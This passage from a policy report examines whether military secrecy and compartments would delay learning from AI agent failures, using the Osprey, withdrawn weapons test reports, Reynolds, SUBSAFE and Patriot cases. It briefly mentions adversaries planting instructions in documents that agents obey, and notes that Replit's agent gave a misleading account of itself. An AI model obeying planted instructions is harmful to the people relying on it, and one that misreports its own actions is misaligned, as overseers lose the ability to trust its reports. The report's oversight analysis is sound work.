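| 6 months | 94% | 69% | 16% |
| 12 months | Over 99.9% | 99% | 63% |

The 63% is the chance that at least one compartment has recognized the pattern, so it makes separation look better than it is. Any particular compartment has only an 8% chance of having done so after a year. If readers fixed the fault immediately and perfectly once they recognized it, a pooled office would prevent about nine of the first year's 12 failures, while 12 separate compartments, each fixing only its own copy of the agent, would prevent about 0.3 in total.

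Pooling reports is this valuable only because the compartments share a model, so every report is evidence about every copy, and one repair can work for all of them. If each compartment used a different model, 12 similar errors might have 12 causes, and a repair in one compartment might not help the others.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful when compartments share a model. A new version could introduce a fault everywhere at once, causing one failure in each of three compartments in the same week. An office that pooled their reports could recognize the pattern within days, while each compartment would see only one odd result and perhaps blame the user. The calculation probably understates the value of pooling in such cases.

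It could also overstate the value of pooling, because if half the failures happen in one busy compartment, the chance that some compartment has three within three months rises from 2.6% to about 19%. Pooling also creates false alarms. An office that collects every agent failure will soon have three that look alike by coincidence, and it will need the logs and model versions to tell whether they share a cause.

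The most important assumption may be that people report every failure. If they report only one in four, the pooled office has a 58% chance of noticing the problem within a year. If they report everything, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 12 separate compartments would notice it in the same time. Poor reporting can therefore delay recognition about as much as strict separation.

### How the Pentagon groups its secret programs

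The Department of Defense already groups some secret programs together, under rules in its *Management, Administration, and Oversight of DoD Special Access Programs* (2024). *Special access programs* are the department's formal structure for compartments. Broad "umbrellas" are at the top, followed by compartments and then sub-compartments. Similar capabilities or information belong in the same compartment or sub-compartment, but each program at every level still counts as separate.

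This resembles the middle column of the table, but the groups are wrong for catching an AI fault. Grouping by capability might put two satellite sensors together and a submarine program elsewhere. If all three used the same commercial model, the grouping would help the satellite programs learn from each other but would not connect them to the submarine program.

The officials who oversee these programs have a wider view. The department has a central office for them, and the services and several under secretaries have their own. These officials must make sure that programs do not duplicate or overlap, and each year they review whether programs still need the extra protection. If they were given the reports and assigned to compare them, they would be well placed to notice that the same model had failed in five programs.

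An overseer could then send a warning that reveals very little, such as "Do not let this model overwrite records without approval." The warning would not reveal whether the program involved satellites or submarines, though the department might still want to hide that a program used the model at all. If users needed the details of a failure, sharing them would be slower. For example, the Joint Staff must coordinate any request to admit people at a combatant command to one of these programs.

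### The Osprey's unresolved risks

The calculation doesn't cover what happens after somebody recognizes the pattern. Officials recognized several dangers with the V-22 Osprey but failed to warn the crews or fix the aircraft in time.

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane. In June 2025 the Marine Corps had 348, the Air Force 52 and the Navy 29. A joint program office oversees all three versions. It is roughly equivalent to the pooled office in the example, because it is responsible for a design that several organizations share. According to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025), four fatal accidents since 2022 had killed 20 service members. In fiscal 2023 and 2024, the rates of serious Osprey accidents per flight hour in the Marine Corps and Air Force were 36% to 88% higher than each service's average for the previous eight years.

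In *Osprey Aircraft*, Moldafsky (2026), the GAO director responsible for the subject, described the backlog to two House subcommittees. Since 2010 the Osprey program office had identified 79 *system safety risk assessments*, each covering a danger in the aircraft or its equipment. By June 2025 it had closed 45 and left 34 unresolved. Staff had not yet analyzed or acted on 19 of the unresolved risks and were monitoring the other 15 for trends.

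Six of the 34 were general hazards of military flying, such as bird strikes, which the program had accepted permanently. The other 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 had been open for six to 14 years.

In November 2023 a gearbox that drives the rotors failed on an Air Force Osprey off the coast of Japan, and all eight people on board died. Engineering reports suggested that a gear had probably cracked because of a flaw in its metal. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reported that the Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, had known about the risk of such flaws for over a decade but had not told operators. The site based its report on risk assessments that were not public.

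The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) traced the manufacturing problem to 2006 but reported that the joint office did not formally assess or accept the risk until March 2024, four months after the crash. It is unclear how this fits with the earlier assessments, but engineers may have documented the danger without reaching a formal decision about this particular flaw.

According to Moldafsky, the Air Force's accident investigation also found that the office had not shared the results of earlier gearbox assessments. This left each service less able to change its guidance and training. A warning might not have saved the crew, but it would have let the Air Force decide how cautiously its pilots should respond to signs of gearbox trouble.

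The services also did not share enough information with each other. From 2020 to 2025, they held no joint conference or other forum on flying the Osprey and handling its emergencies. Individual services changed their procedures during that time, sometimes for safety reasons, but did not readily share the changes. The services met in May 2025 but had no formal plan to meet again. Hazard and accident reports did not routinely reach safety staff in the other services, and maintenance data on some shared parts was unreliable.

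Osprey units also told the joint office that shortages of experienced maintenance staff and aircrew were among their top safety issues, but the office ruled these out of scope because each service manages its own personnel and training. Yet human error in operating the aircraft accounted for 138 of the 242 reported causes of serious accidents, compared with 73 for equipment failures. An office in charge of military AI could make the same mistake if it accepted reports about the model but ignored reports about rushed or poorly trained users.

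NAVAIR reached similar conclusions in its own review. Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* reported 12 mishaps of the most serious class in four years. In five of them, risks already in NAVAIR's database had led to catastrophic outcomes. Officials had reviewed the program in 2001, 2009 and 2017 without setting up a way to track whether anyone carried out the plans.

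### Why the Osprey fixes took so long

Program and service officials gave GAO mostly practical reasons for the delays. They had to compete for money, and their priorities shifted. Some repairs were hard to engineer, and it was difficult to take aircraft out of service for changes across three fleets. Communication between the program office and the units was poor, and nobody continuously checked progress on each risk. The NAVAIR review added that the three services have different missions and accept different levels of risk.

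*U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (The Aviationist, 2025) describes NAVAIR's call for a "closed loop" in which the program office assesses each risk, tells users about it, introduces temporary protections and keeps pushing for a permanent fix. NAVAIR recommended fitting gears made from cleaner metal by 2033, and Defense One gave 2034 as the date for the full gearbox repair. The Pentagon agreed with all five of GAO's recommendations, but they were all still open in July 2026.

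Money should be less of an obstacle with AI agents than with the Osprey. Replacing gearboxes on more than 400 aircraft takes years, but an office can restrict an agent's permissions in minutes. A failure to warn users would therefore be harder to excuse and probably easier to fix.

### How much secrecy adds

GAO attributed the Osprey's problems to organization and funding, not classification. The risk assessments were not public, but officials could have warned military pilots without publishing the assessments. The case roughly shows how poorly reports can travel when classification is not the main barrier. Even if the Pentagon declassified every report of an agent failure, many offices still might not hear about the failures that affected them.

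Secrecy would probably have made it harder to pass on warnings about the Osprey informally. A Marine mechanic who notices something odd can call a friend in the Air Force, even if the two services have not held a conference in years, but someone in a compartmented program may not know whom to call. Nobody can measure how much worse secrecy would have made the problem, because there is no public record of an equally troubled secret aircraft to compare with the Osprey.

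Secrecy also reduces outside pressure. Reporters, bereaved families and auditors had enough information to press the Osprey program for answers, although members of Congress complained about delays in getting safety data. Even GAO's public account of the Ukraine training omits sensitive information about what hindered the department's assessments. Outsiders would have far less information if an AI agent failed inside a special access program.

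The most useful remedy probably differs between networks. On GenAI.mil, where classification is not the main obstacle, a clear duty to record failures and a person responsible for warning other offices would probably help more than any change to secrecy rules. In compartments, better reporting habits would help much less on their own. If people in the 12 compartments reported one failure in four, and no reports were shared between compartments, the chance that any compartment would see a third report within a year would be 2.6%.

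## What testers, auditors, courts and the press can still reveal

Outsiders can learn how a military system fails from the Pentagon's weapons testers, auditors, lawsuits and the press. These sources have exposed bad rifles, drones and aircraft. Auditors and reporters, for example, told the public about the Osprey's unresolved risks. An AI agent's failures would be harder to expose, partly because of secrecy and partly because an agent's mistake leaves so little for anyone to notice.

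### The withdrawn test reports

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, partly because troops in Vietnam had received M16 rifles that jammed. The office oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. Its unclassified annual report summarized a much larger body of work for the public. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* counted 47 other reports in fiscal 2024, including a classified assessment of missile defense.

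On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of these annual reports from its public website. Its director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel, citing a Bloomberg story. Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?* cites a defense official who said the office had moved the reports to a secure network that requires a Common Access Card. The department argued that adversaries could use AI to combine "disparate, unclassified data points" into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

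Publishing a sentence about a weapon's weakness does more harm than it used to, because language models can connect it to other public documents. Suppose a test report mentions that a ship's radar loses small targets in bad weather. A budget document from another year shows that the Navy postponed the upgrade, and a contract notice shows which ships still carry the old radar. None of the three reveals much alone, but together they show which ships have the weakness. An analyst might once have needed weeks to connect them and would have done so for only a few important weapons. A language model can do it for every program in 25 years of reports, and again whenever a new document appears. The rule that lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items is based on the same concern.

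The argument is even stronger for AI agents. An enemy needs a missile within range to exploit a weak radar, but may only need to get an agent to read a document if the agent obeys instructions planted in it. The enemy can also practice on the commercial version of the same model.

But the removal did little to keep the old reports from anyone. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that on August 17 the files were still on the department's website for anyone who had the address or used a search engine. POGO also posted its own copies. A foreign intelligence service that wanted the reports has had up to 25 years to download them. The case for withholding future reports is better, but the official did not clarify whether those would appear only on the secure network.

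AI can also help the people who want weapons fixed. A congressional aide could use the same tools to find a defect that recurs across reports, or to check whether the Navy ever installed the upgrade it had postponed.

In a letter to Secretary Hegseth dated August 12, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected to the withdrawal of the reports (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They accepted that some findings must be classified. The law already provides for this by requiring the director to give Congress an unclassified version, free of restrictions on sharing, whenever the full report is classified or CUI. The withdrawn reports were all unclassified, so Warren and Norcross saw no clear justification for withholding them. They asked what analysis had led to the decision and demanded that the department restore the reports.

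POGO pointed to a second law, which requires the Pentagon to post on a public website the reports it must send to Congress. This objection seems more direct, because Congress had already received the old reports. The department said it would continue to meet its legal obligations, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports to Enhance Security* (2026), a summary of a Federal News Network article.

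The department had restricted access to the reports before, without citing AI. It took them off its website after the attacks of September 11, 2001, though people could still request printed copies. Tom Christie, who directed the office at the time, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Christie later favored putting them back, and by May 2026 the website listed every report since 2000. Defense Daily reported that during the Biden administration the office reserved more specific findings for a restricted edition, which Warren also opposed. This history gives outsiders a reason to ask for more evidence than the department has offered for its AI argument, though it does not refute that argument.

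### Fewer testers

Staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office may leave fewer test reports to release. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorized civilian positions from 126 to 30 and end its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. Staffing had recovered to 45 positions by September.

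The remaining staff told auditors that they had more programs to follow, sometimes in fields they did not know well. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programs to 173 in a year, or from 251 to 152 by POGO's count. Some programs left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being canceled, so staff cuts do not explain the whole decline.

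Coverage was thinnest among programs on the *middle tier of acquisition*, a fast track for getting new equipment to troops. Congress had given DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs. By February 2026 the office's oversight list included 15 of about 110. The services can test the other 95 or so themselves, but their testers answer to the same leaders who want the equipment delivered. DOT&E staff worried that the services could choose the fast track to avoid tests that the law requires for larger programs. These are risks, and GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected defect.

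The cuts eliminated the office's directorate for emerging technologies. They also reduced its cyber assessment program from ten positions to five, but the program was back to nine by January 2026, according to GAO. Cyber testers are probably best prepared to try planting instructions in a document that an agent will read.

Even a fully staffed office would miss most agent failures because it follows weapons programs. It might test an agent that helps aim a missile, but the agent that merged two part numbers belongs to no weapons program and would be unlikely to get onto the list. The reorganization also made classified programs harder to oversee, because staff lost some of their secure workspace. GAO raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee such programs.

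### Audits that the public cannot read

Auditors can examine records that reporters never see, but the department can limit what they publish. In July 2026, the department blocked the release of a GAO report on the F-35 fighter because it considered the contents controlled unclassified information (CUI), according to Responsible Statecraft.

Sometimes the public sees only an audit's title. In December 2025, the DoD Office of Inspector General listed an audit of how cyber protection teams report their readiness, with a note that it was classified and that no redacted version was available. The public can tell from the listing that the office examined the subject, but not whether the teams were ready.

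Outsiders can sometimes make a withdrawn report public again if someone saved a copy before it was taken down. *In the News* (Aftergood, 2006) recounts that when the department withdrew an inspector general's critical report on information security in a missile defense system, the trade publication Federal Computer Week posted a copy. POGO did much the same with the test reports 20 years later.

For AI agents, audits are better at finding missing procedures than individual failures. GAO found the gap in the Pentagon's rules on AI purchases by reading the department's policies. An auditor who asked ten supply offices for their records of agent errors might find that eight kept none. That finding would be worth publishing, and officials would have trouble arguing that the lack of records was a military secret.

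### Leaked test results

In November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* described failed tests that the military had not announced, drawing on an Air Force test summary and interviews with more than a dozen people. One of Anduril's Altius drones, released from an aircraft over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, nosedived 8,000 feet into the ground. A second Altius spiraled down in a separate test. The Air Force confirmed the demonstration had taken place but declined to say more. Ukraine's armed forces, which had received Altius drones, would not discuss their performance, citing laws on state secrets.

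The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) appeared the same week and covered the drone boats that stalled in a Navy test. Its reporters had seen the Navy's routine follow-up report, in which personnel complained that company representatives had misguided the military. Four sailors had added warnings, which was unusual for such a report, according to the extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

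Anduril told Reuters that the crashes were "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests and that the Altius had flown for more than 2,000 hours. It did not say how those flights had gone, and Reuters could not determine how many had failed. Readers therefore could not calculate a failure rate or tell whether the crashes were alarming, as two in five flights would be, or closer to two in 500, which might be normal for a new drone.

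The company also published a long reply, which Chomsky quoted extensively in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. Anduril argued that it fails often because it tests constantly, and that reporters had selected a few failures and left out the context. It said that after a software problem made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, engineers paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. It also said that a software fault had stopped the boats, and that engineers fixed it before testing resumed.

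Anduril has a point about testing, because companies may test less or hide more if every crash becomes a scandal. But the sailors complained about what the company had told them, which frequent testing does not address. In an interview with Semafor, Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, dismissed the coverage as what happens "when you disrupt an industry". The company posted its account of the problems only after Reuters had asked for comment. As with Amazon's outdated wiki, press coverage prompted a technical explanation that the company might otherwise have kept to itself.

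Drone failures are easier for reporters to cover because crashes are visible. A video of one of Anduril's Ghost helicopters spinning out of control appeared on an Instagram account run by an Army veteran. Reuters also obtained videos of one drone boat hitting another in a Navy test off California, as Jeans reported. But when an agent overwrites a stock record, there is nothing to film. A reporter would need the log or a clerk willing to describe what happened, and a clerk who discloses a log classified Secret risks prison. Whistleblower protections proposed in 2026 might make it safer to approach Congress, but they would not make it legal to send the log to a newspaper.

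### The crash report that no judge read

In October 1948 an engine caught fire on an Air Force B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed near Waycross, Georgia, and killed nine of the 13 people on board, including three civilian engineers. The engineers' widows sued the government and asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the surviving crew.

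The Air Force refused to release the report, saying that doing so would harm national security, flying safety and the development of secret equipment. The trial judge offered to check this claim by reading the report in private, but the government refused, and the judge ruled for the widows.

The Supreme Court reversed the ruling 6–3 in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the case that established the modern state secrets privilege. The head of the department must formally claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military secrets, and examines the claim more closely when the other side has a greater need for the evidence. Because the Air Force had offered to let the surviving crew testify, the justices thought the widows could manage without the report and held that the trial judge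 should not have insisted on seeing it. The widows settled for $170,000, $55,000 less than the trial court had awarded them.

The Air Force declassified the report in the 1990s, and Judy Palya Loether, the daughter of one of the engineers, found it through an internet search in 2000. It contained almost nothing about the secret equipment, but it showed that the Air Force had not installed heat shields that its own technical orders required to prevent engine fires. The investigators concluded that the plane had not been safe to fly.

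The families tried to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived the courts. A federal appeals court rejected the argument in 2005, partly because the Air Force's claim could be read as protecting information about the B-29 itself, which might have been sensitive at the time. The report therefore does not prove that officials lied in the original case. But it contained strong evidence for the widows, and the government won the right to withhold it without any judge reading it.

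The reasoning in *Reynolds* applies poorly to AI agents. A surviving crew member could describe the fire, whereas a person who used an agent can testify about the request and the result but not the steps in between, which only the log shows. Someone suing over an agent's error would therefore need the log more than the widows needed the accident report, and a judge would have better grounds for reading it in private. But if the judge was satisfied that the log contained military secrets, the plaintiff could not obtain it, however great the need.

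Most agent failures would never reach a judge. Service members generally cannot sue the government over injuries connected with their service. The law that allows civilians to sue excludes wartime combat and injuries abroad, so relatives of villagers in a wrongly bombed building could not use it. An injured service member might sue the company that made the agent, as Captain Hoover sued the makers of his ejection equipment, but the government could still claim the privilege over the log. Nobody has been hurt in the case of the merged part numbers, so there is no injured person to bring a suit.

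### Enforcing the rule against hiding mistakes

The Obama administration's ban on classifying information to hide mistakes also covers violations of law and inefficiency, and President Reagan's 1982 order on classification contained nearly the same words. The ban depends on motive, because it applies only when officials classify information "in order to" conceal such things. If a document contains both a real military secret and an embarrassing mistake, the secret can justify classifying it, even if the official is glad the mistake will stay hidden. Proving that an official broke the ban requires evidence of motive, and much of that evidence may also be classified.

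The order provides several ways to challenge a marking:

- People with authorized access can challenge it inside their agency without retaliation and can appeal to an interagency panel.
- Members of the public can request a declassification review and appeal to the same panel, but they must describe the document well enough for officials to find it.
- The director of ISOO can order an agency to declassify information that it classified in violation of the order, although the agency can appeal to the president.

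An outsider can hardly describe a report he does not know exists, so challenges from insiders matter most when an agent failure is undisclosed. A technician who thought her office had marked the parts mix-up Secret to protect its reputation could challenge the marking. But she would be accusing her own supervisors, and the promise of no retaliation might not reassure her.

Officials who knowingly, willfully or negligently break the order can be reprimanded or lose pay, access to classified information or their jobs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *EO 13526* (2010) requires officials with original authority to classify information to take yearly training on overclassification and these penalties. However, publicly known punishments for overclassification are very rare, while people who leak secrets can go to prison. The order bars officials from classifying information when they have significant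 doubt about the need to, but an official thinking about his career has good reason to classify it anyway.

Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order. They can request a document under the Freedom of Information Act and ask a judge to decide whether it is properly classified, but judges usually rely on the agency's written explanation. The rule would not have helped with the weapons test reports either, because the department stopped linking to them without ever classifying them.

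### When the model is opaque too

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that AI will make secret government decisions even harder to check. The public cannot oversee classified decisions directly, so it relies on overseers such as congressional committees, courts, government lawyers and inspectors general. They already struggle because congressional staffs are small, expertise is scarce and courts largely defer to the executive.

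Users and even programmers often cannot explain why an AI model produced a particular recommendation. An inspector with clearance to read the secret files could therefore still find nobody who understands the model's reasoning. Deeks argues that secrecy encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that outsiders with different priorities help to counter them. She does not assume that officials are malicious or incompetent.

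Secrecy and the opacity of models seem to make each other worse. People learn about opaque models largely by experiment, as Anthropic did after the break-ins, and it helps when more people can experiment. If only a few people with clearance can rerun a military agent, a wrong explanation may survive longer. For example, investigators might decide that the agent confused two buildings because of a poor photograph, when it actually confused them because their names were similar.

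The argument applies less to ordinary failures, where classification is a bigger obstacle than the model's opacity. People can see in a log that a model overwrote the wrong record, and remove its permission to overwrite records, without understanding its internal workings.

Higher Education Whisperer's *Welcome to the Next War* (2024), a blog post about one of Deeks's lectures, objected that engineers can build AI systems that explain their decisions when asked. This may be true of some systems, but what a language model says about itself is weak evidence, as Lemkin found with Replit's agent.

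Congress has a more basic difficulty in knowing what to ask about. *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, highlights her warning that legislators may not know which incidents to investigate because they may not know that AI was involved. Deeks proposes that the executive report certain uses of AI to Congress, as it does with covert operations. Patel replies that such reports suit separate, identifiable actions, whereas an AI system may run in the background all day. Congress would have to specify which decisions or incidents it wanted to hear about.

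The department could argue that internal oversight is enough, and it made a version of this argument when it moved the test reports to a network for "authorized personnel". Insiders with clearances can read the logs, question the operators and rerun the agent, while outsiders often have to work from partial information, as did the reporters who could not calculate how often the Altius crashed. Witnesses may also be more honest in private, which is why the safety privilege exists. For an error like the merged part numbers, a competent internal review would probably find everything that matters.

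But internal oversight depends on people whom the department can overrule or dismiss. Patel notes that the privacy and civil liberties offices assigned to oversee national security AI have historically lacked the access and resources to do so. DOT&E was in a much stronger position because its independence was written into law, its staff were cleared, and it could report directly to Congress, but Hegseth eliminated about three-quarters of its civilian positions with a single memorandum. Congress's 2026 spending law required the office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of the law's passage, and the office missed the deadline. GAO published its audit in June, more than a year after the cuts.

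## Whether secretive military organizations have learned from past failures

If a military organization reliably corrects its own mistakes, it matters less that outsiders cannot read its records. In one of the best examples, the US Navy rewrote its safety rules within months of a submarine sinking in 1963. It has never lost a submarine certified under those rules, although most of the investigation stayed secret for 57 years. Other cases are less reassuring, and in several of them, as with the submarine, people inside the organization had seen signs of the problem before anyone died.

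### The loss of USS Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive off the northeastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best guess at what happened. A pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, which shut down the reactor and left the submarine without propulsion. Compressed air should then have forced the water out of the ballast tanks and lifted the submarine, but ice blocked the air pipes.

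The shipyard already had evidence of bad joints. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last maintenance period, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new technique, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship, and found that 14 percent were substandard. If the untested joints were no better, Thresher went to sea with more than 400 bad ones. Nobody had tested the emergency ballast system at greater depths, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. The builders had reserved their strictest standards for the reactor plant, according to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*

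The Navy immediately limited how deep all its submarines could dive. In June it created a safety program called SUBSAFE, and in December it issued the program's certification rules, which drew on 19 recommendations from a court of inquiry. The Navy therefore had workable rules in eight months, but it revised them 37 times over the next 11 years before compiling them into a manual.

### How SUBSAFE works

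SUBSAFE aims to keep water out of the submarine and to get the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. Engineers mark every part that matters to either aim, and anyone who works on those parts must sign a record of what they did and how they tested it. The Navy will not certify the submarine without these records, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". According to a later War Department article, material records can go back as far as the quarry a metal came from.

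Three offices must agree before a submarine goes to sea. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule, the technical authority sets the engineering standards, and the safety office audits the work, including that of contractors. Any of the three can stop certification until a problem is resolved, so a manager who is behind schedule can't waive a standard alone.

Sullivan counted 16 submarines lost outside combat from 1915 to 1963, about one every three years. In the four decades that followed, the Navy lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. Scorpion was not SUBSAFE certified, but the Navy believes the program would not have prevented its loss.

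The comparison somewhat overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because 13 of the 16 earlier losses happened before the end of World War II. From 1946 through 1963 the Navy lost three submarines, or one every six years. At that rate it would have lost about seven more by 2003, and the chance of losing no more than one would have been about 1%, using the same Poisson model as for the compartments. Three losses give only a rough estimate of the rate, and submarines and training improved in other ways too. Still, the record is strong evidence that the Navy learned something.

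The Navy nearly forgot some of what it had learned. In the mid-1980s, audits and a senior review found that people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of requirements, which Sullivan blamed on complacency after years of success. By then the Navy had set up an independent safety office. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

### What secrecy cost the submarine force

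The shipyards, engineering offices and crews that had to change their work received the new rules, but the Navy told the public very little. By 2020 it had released only 19 of more than 1,700 pages of testimony, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *USS Thresher (SSN-593) Disaster* (2020). James Bryant, a retired captain who had commanded a submarine of the same class, sued for the rest, and a judge ordered the Navy to review 300 pages a month (Lawfare, 2020).

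After reading about 3,000 pages, Bryant concluded that there had been no cover-up and that the Navy's procedures had not kept pace with its technology (Associated Press' *Skipper* (2021)). But secrecy had hindered teaching even inside the Navy. The Navy had long held annual training on Thresher, which includes a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, but its safety instructors had lacked easy access to the details. Bryant said in USNI News' *Panel* (2021) that they could now take the documents home and use them in class.

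SUBSAFE also developed partly in public. The Navy testified about Thresher to a congressional committee in 1963 and 1964, and the testimony is in the Congressional Record. Unlike most agent errors, the loss of a submarine and 129 people was impossible to hide.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army air-defense system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them largely automatically. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles, none of which caused any damage. They also shot down a British Tornado on March 22, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between those dates, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery. Nobody was hurt in that incident.

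Soldiers had seen similar faults before the war. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), a television investigation by a reporter who had been embedded with a Patriot battalion, described radars that showed friendly aircraft as enemy missiles and displayed missiles that did not exist. In Kuwait, an employee of the manufacturer, Raytheon, burst into the operations center shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told the reporters that they had nearly shot down a Navy jet. An officer said his daily reports about the false tracks went to higher command. The military's ground rules barred the reporters from mentioning any of this at the time.

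A battery in Jordan had the same problem before the invasion, but units in Kuwait supporting the Marines did not hear about it. The public knows this because an Army base posted an internal lessons-learned report online by mistake. According to the report, sharing the experience could have minimized the problem. The units presumably had the clearances to warn each other, so secrecy toward the public does not explain why they did not. White's father believed that the Army had not warned Navy and Air Force pilots either.

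The two governments later published very different amounts.

| Released | Publisher | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| May 14, 2004 | British Ministry of Defence | Eight contributory factors in the Tornado shootdown, with recommendations |
| May 14, 2004 | US Central Command | The Tornado's transponder failed, and the Patriot crew followed the rules |
| December 10, 2004 | US Central Command | Two batteries and a command center all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile |
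| January 2005 | Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel | Three general weaknesses; the full report is classified |

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which Caplin (2004), a junior minister, gave to Parliament, is useful to engineers. It states that the Patriot computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was too broad because it covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They could not see the wider air picture because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They had also not loaded one of the codes for identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a radio signal. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power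 without alerting its crew.

The Pentagon's news item, American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's transponder and did not mention that the Patriot software needed attention. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported that the summary on White's death took more than 20 months and did not explain why the operators were fooled. The reason may have been hard to establish because, as Riggs reported, none of the battalion's data recorders were working.

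Insiders learned faster than these dates suggest. By July 2003, an Army briefing had noted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of aircraft (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)). The Army also asked for a study of the human causes, and the U.S. Army Research Laboratory released it to the public.

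Secrecy was also not always the main cause of delay. British investigators praised the US Army for its help with the Tornado inquiry, but struggled to get American technical data in a format their systems could read. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* listed delays in other cases from the same war. One report, on an American attack on a British vehicle, took 20 months to publish because Britain had to persuade the United States to declassify the American findings. Another, on the death of a Royal Marine, took 26 months because the Royal Navy did not know it was supposed to publish it.

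### Whether the Patriot lessons lasted

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radios, new procedures and software that better distinguished aircraft from missiles as fixes. Britain planned to add cockpit warnings to the Tornado for every kind of IFF failure. Neither government's statement included test results, so it is hard to say which country fixed more, even though the British account was fuller.

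The IFF problem had persisted despite earlier warnings. The Defense Science Board (2005) noted that the encrypted version had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that the Board "remains puzzled" why nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Both the Army and the aircraft's operators depended on the equipment, which may have made it easy for each to wait for someone else to fix it.

IFF failed again in December 2024, on a different system. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy jets returning to their aircraft carrier, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. The ship's IFF and its data link to the jets had been malfunctioning for weeks. The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later with many conclusions blacked out, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). By then the pilot's account was on social media. Investigators found that the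 aircrew had been upset that nobody was acting to prevent a repeat, but the admiral overseeing the inquiry recommended sending the report to dozens of Navy units.

After an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 in December 2026, the Pentagon announced that it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting" (Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*). Later searches for such cases may need both terms.

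### False warnings of nuclear war

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, tested two theories against the history of accidents and false warnings in the secretive organization that ran American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). According to *high reliability theory*, an organization can run dangerous technology safely if it defers to experts and studies its failures. According to *normal accidents theory*, some accidents are unavoidable when a system's parts interact in complicated ways and operators have little time to intervene. Sagan concluded that the nuclear record fit normal accidents theory better.

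Test or training data led to false warnings of a missile attack on the United States at least twice. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile flying from Cuba toward Florida while a test tape was simulating such an attack. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts that in 1979, data from a training tape entered the computers that warned of Soviet missiles, and the United States began preparing to retaliate. Afterward, the military moved its software testing to a separate site.

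Sagan argued that commanders had reasons to play down errors that reflected badly on them, that reports up the chain were often incomplete, and that secrecy kept units from learning about one another's mistakes. Of all these cases, his most directly supports the worry that compartments impede learning. But no American nuclear weapon detonated by accident in those decades. Sagan's evidence doesn't rule out that the safeguards worked, although it includes enough close calls to suggest that luck helped.

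### Errors that begin with the contract

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both theories start too late because they focus on how the military runs a system after it arrives. Many software accidents begin years earlier, when officials and contractors decide what to build. In the traditional *waterfall* method, they write the requirements, then design, build, test and deliver the system in order. Users mostly comment near the end, when changing the design costs too much.

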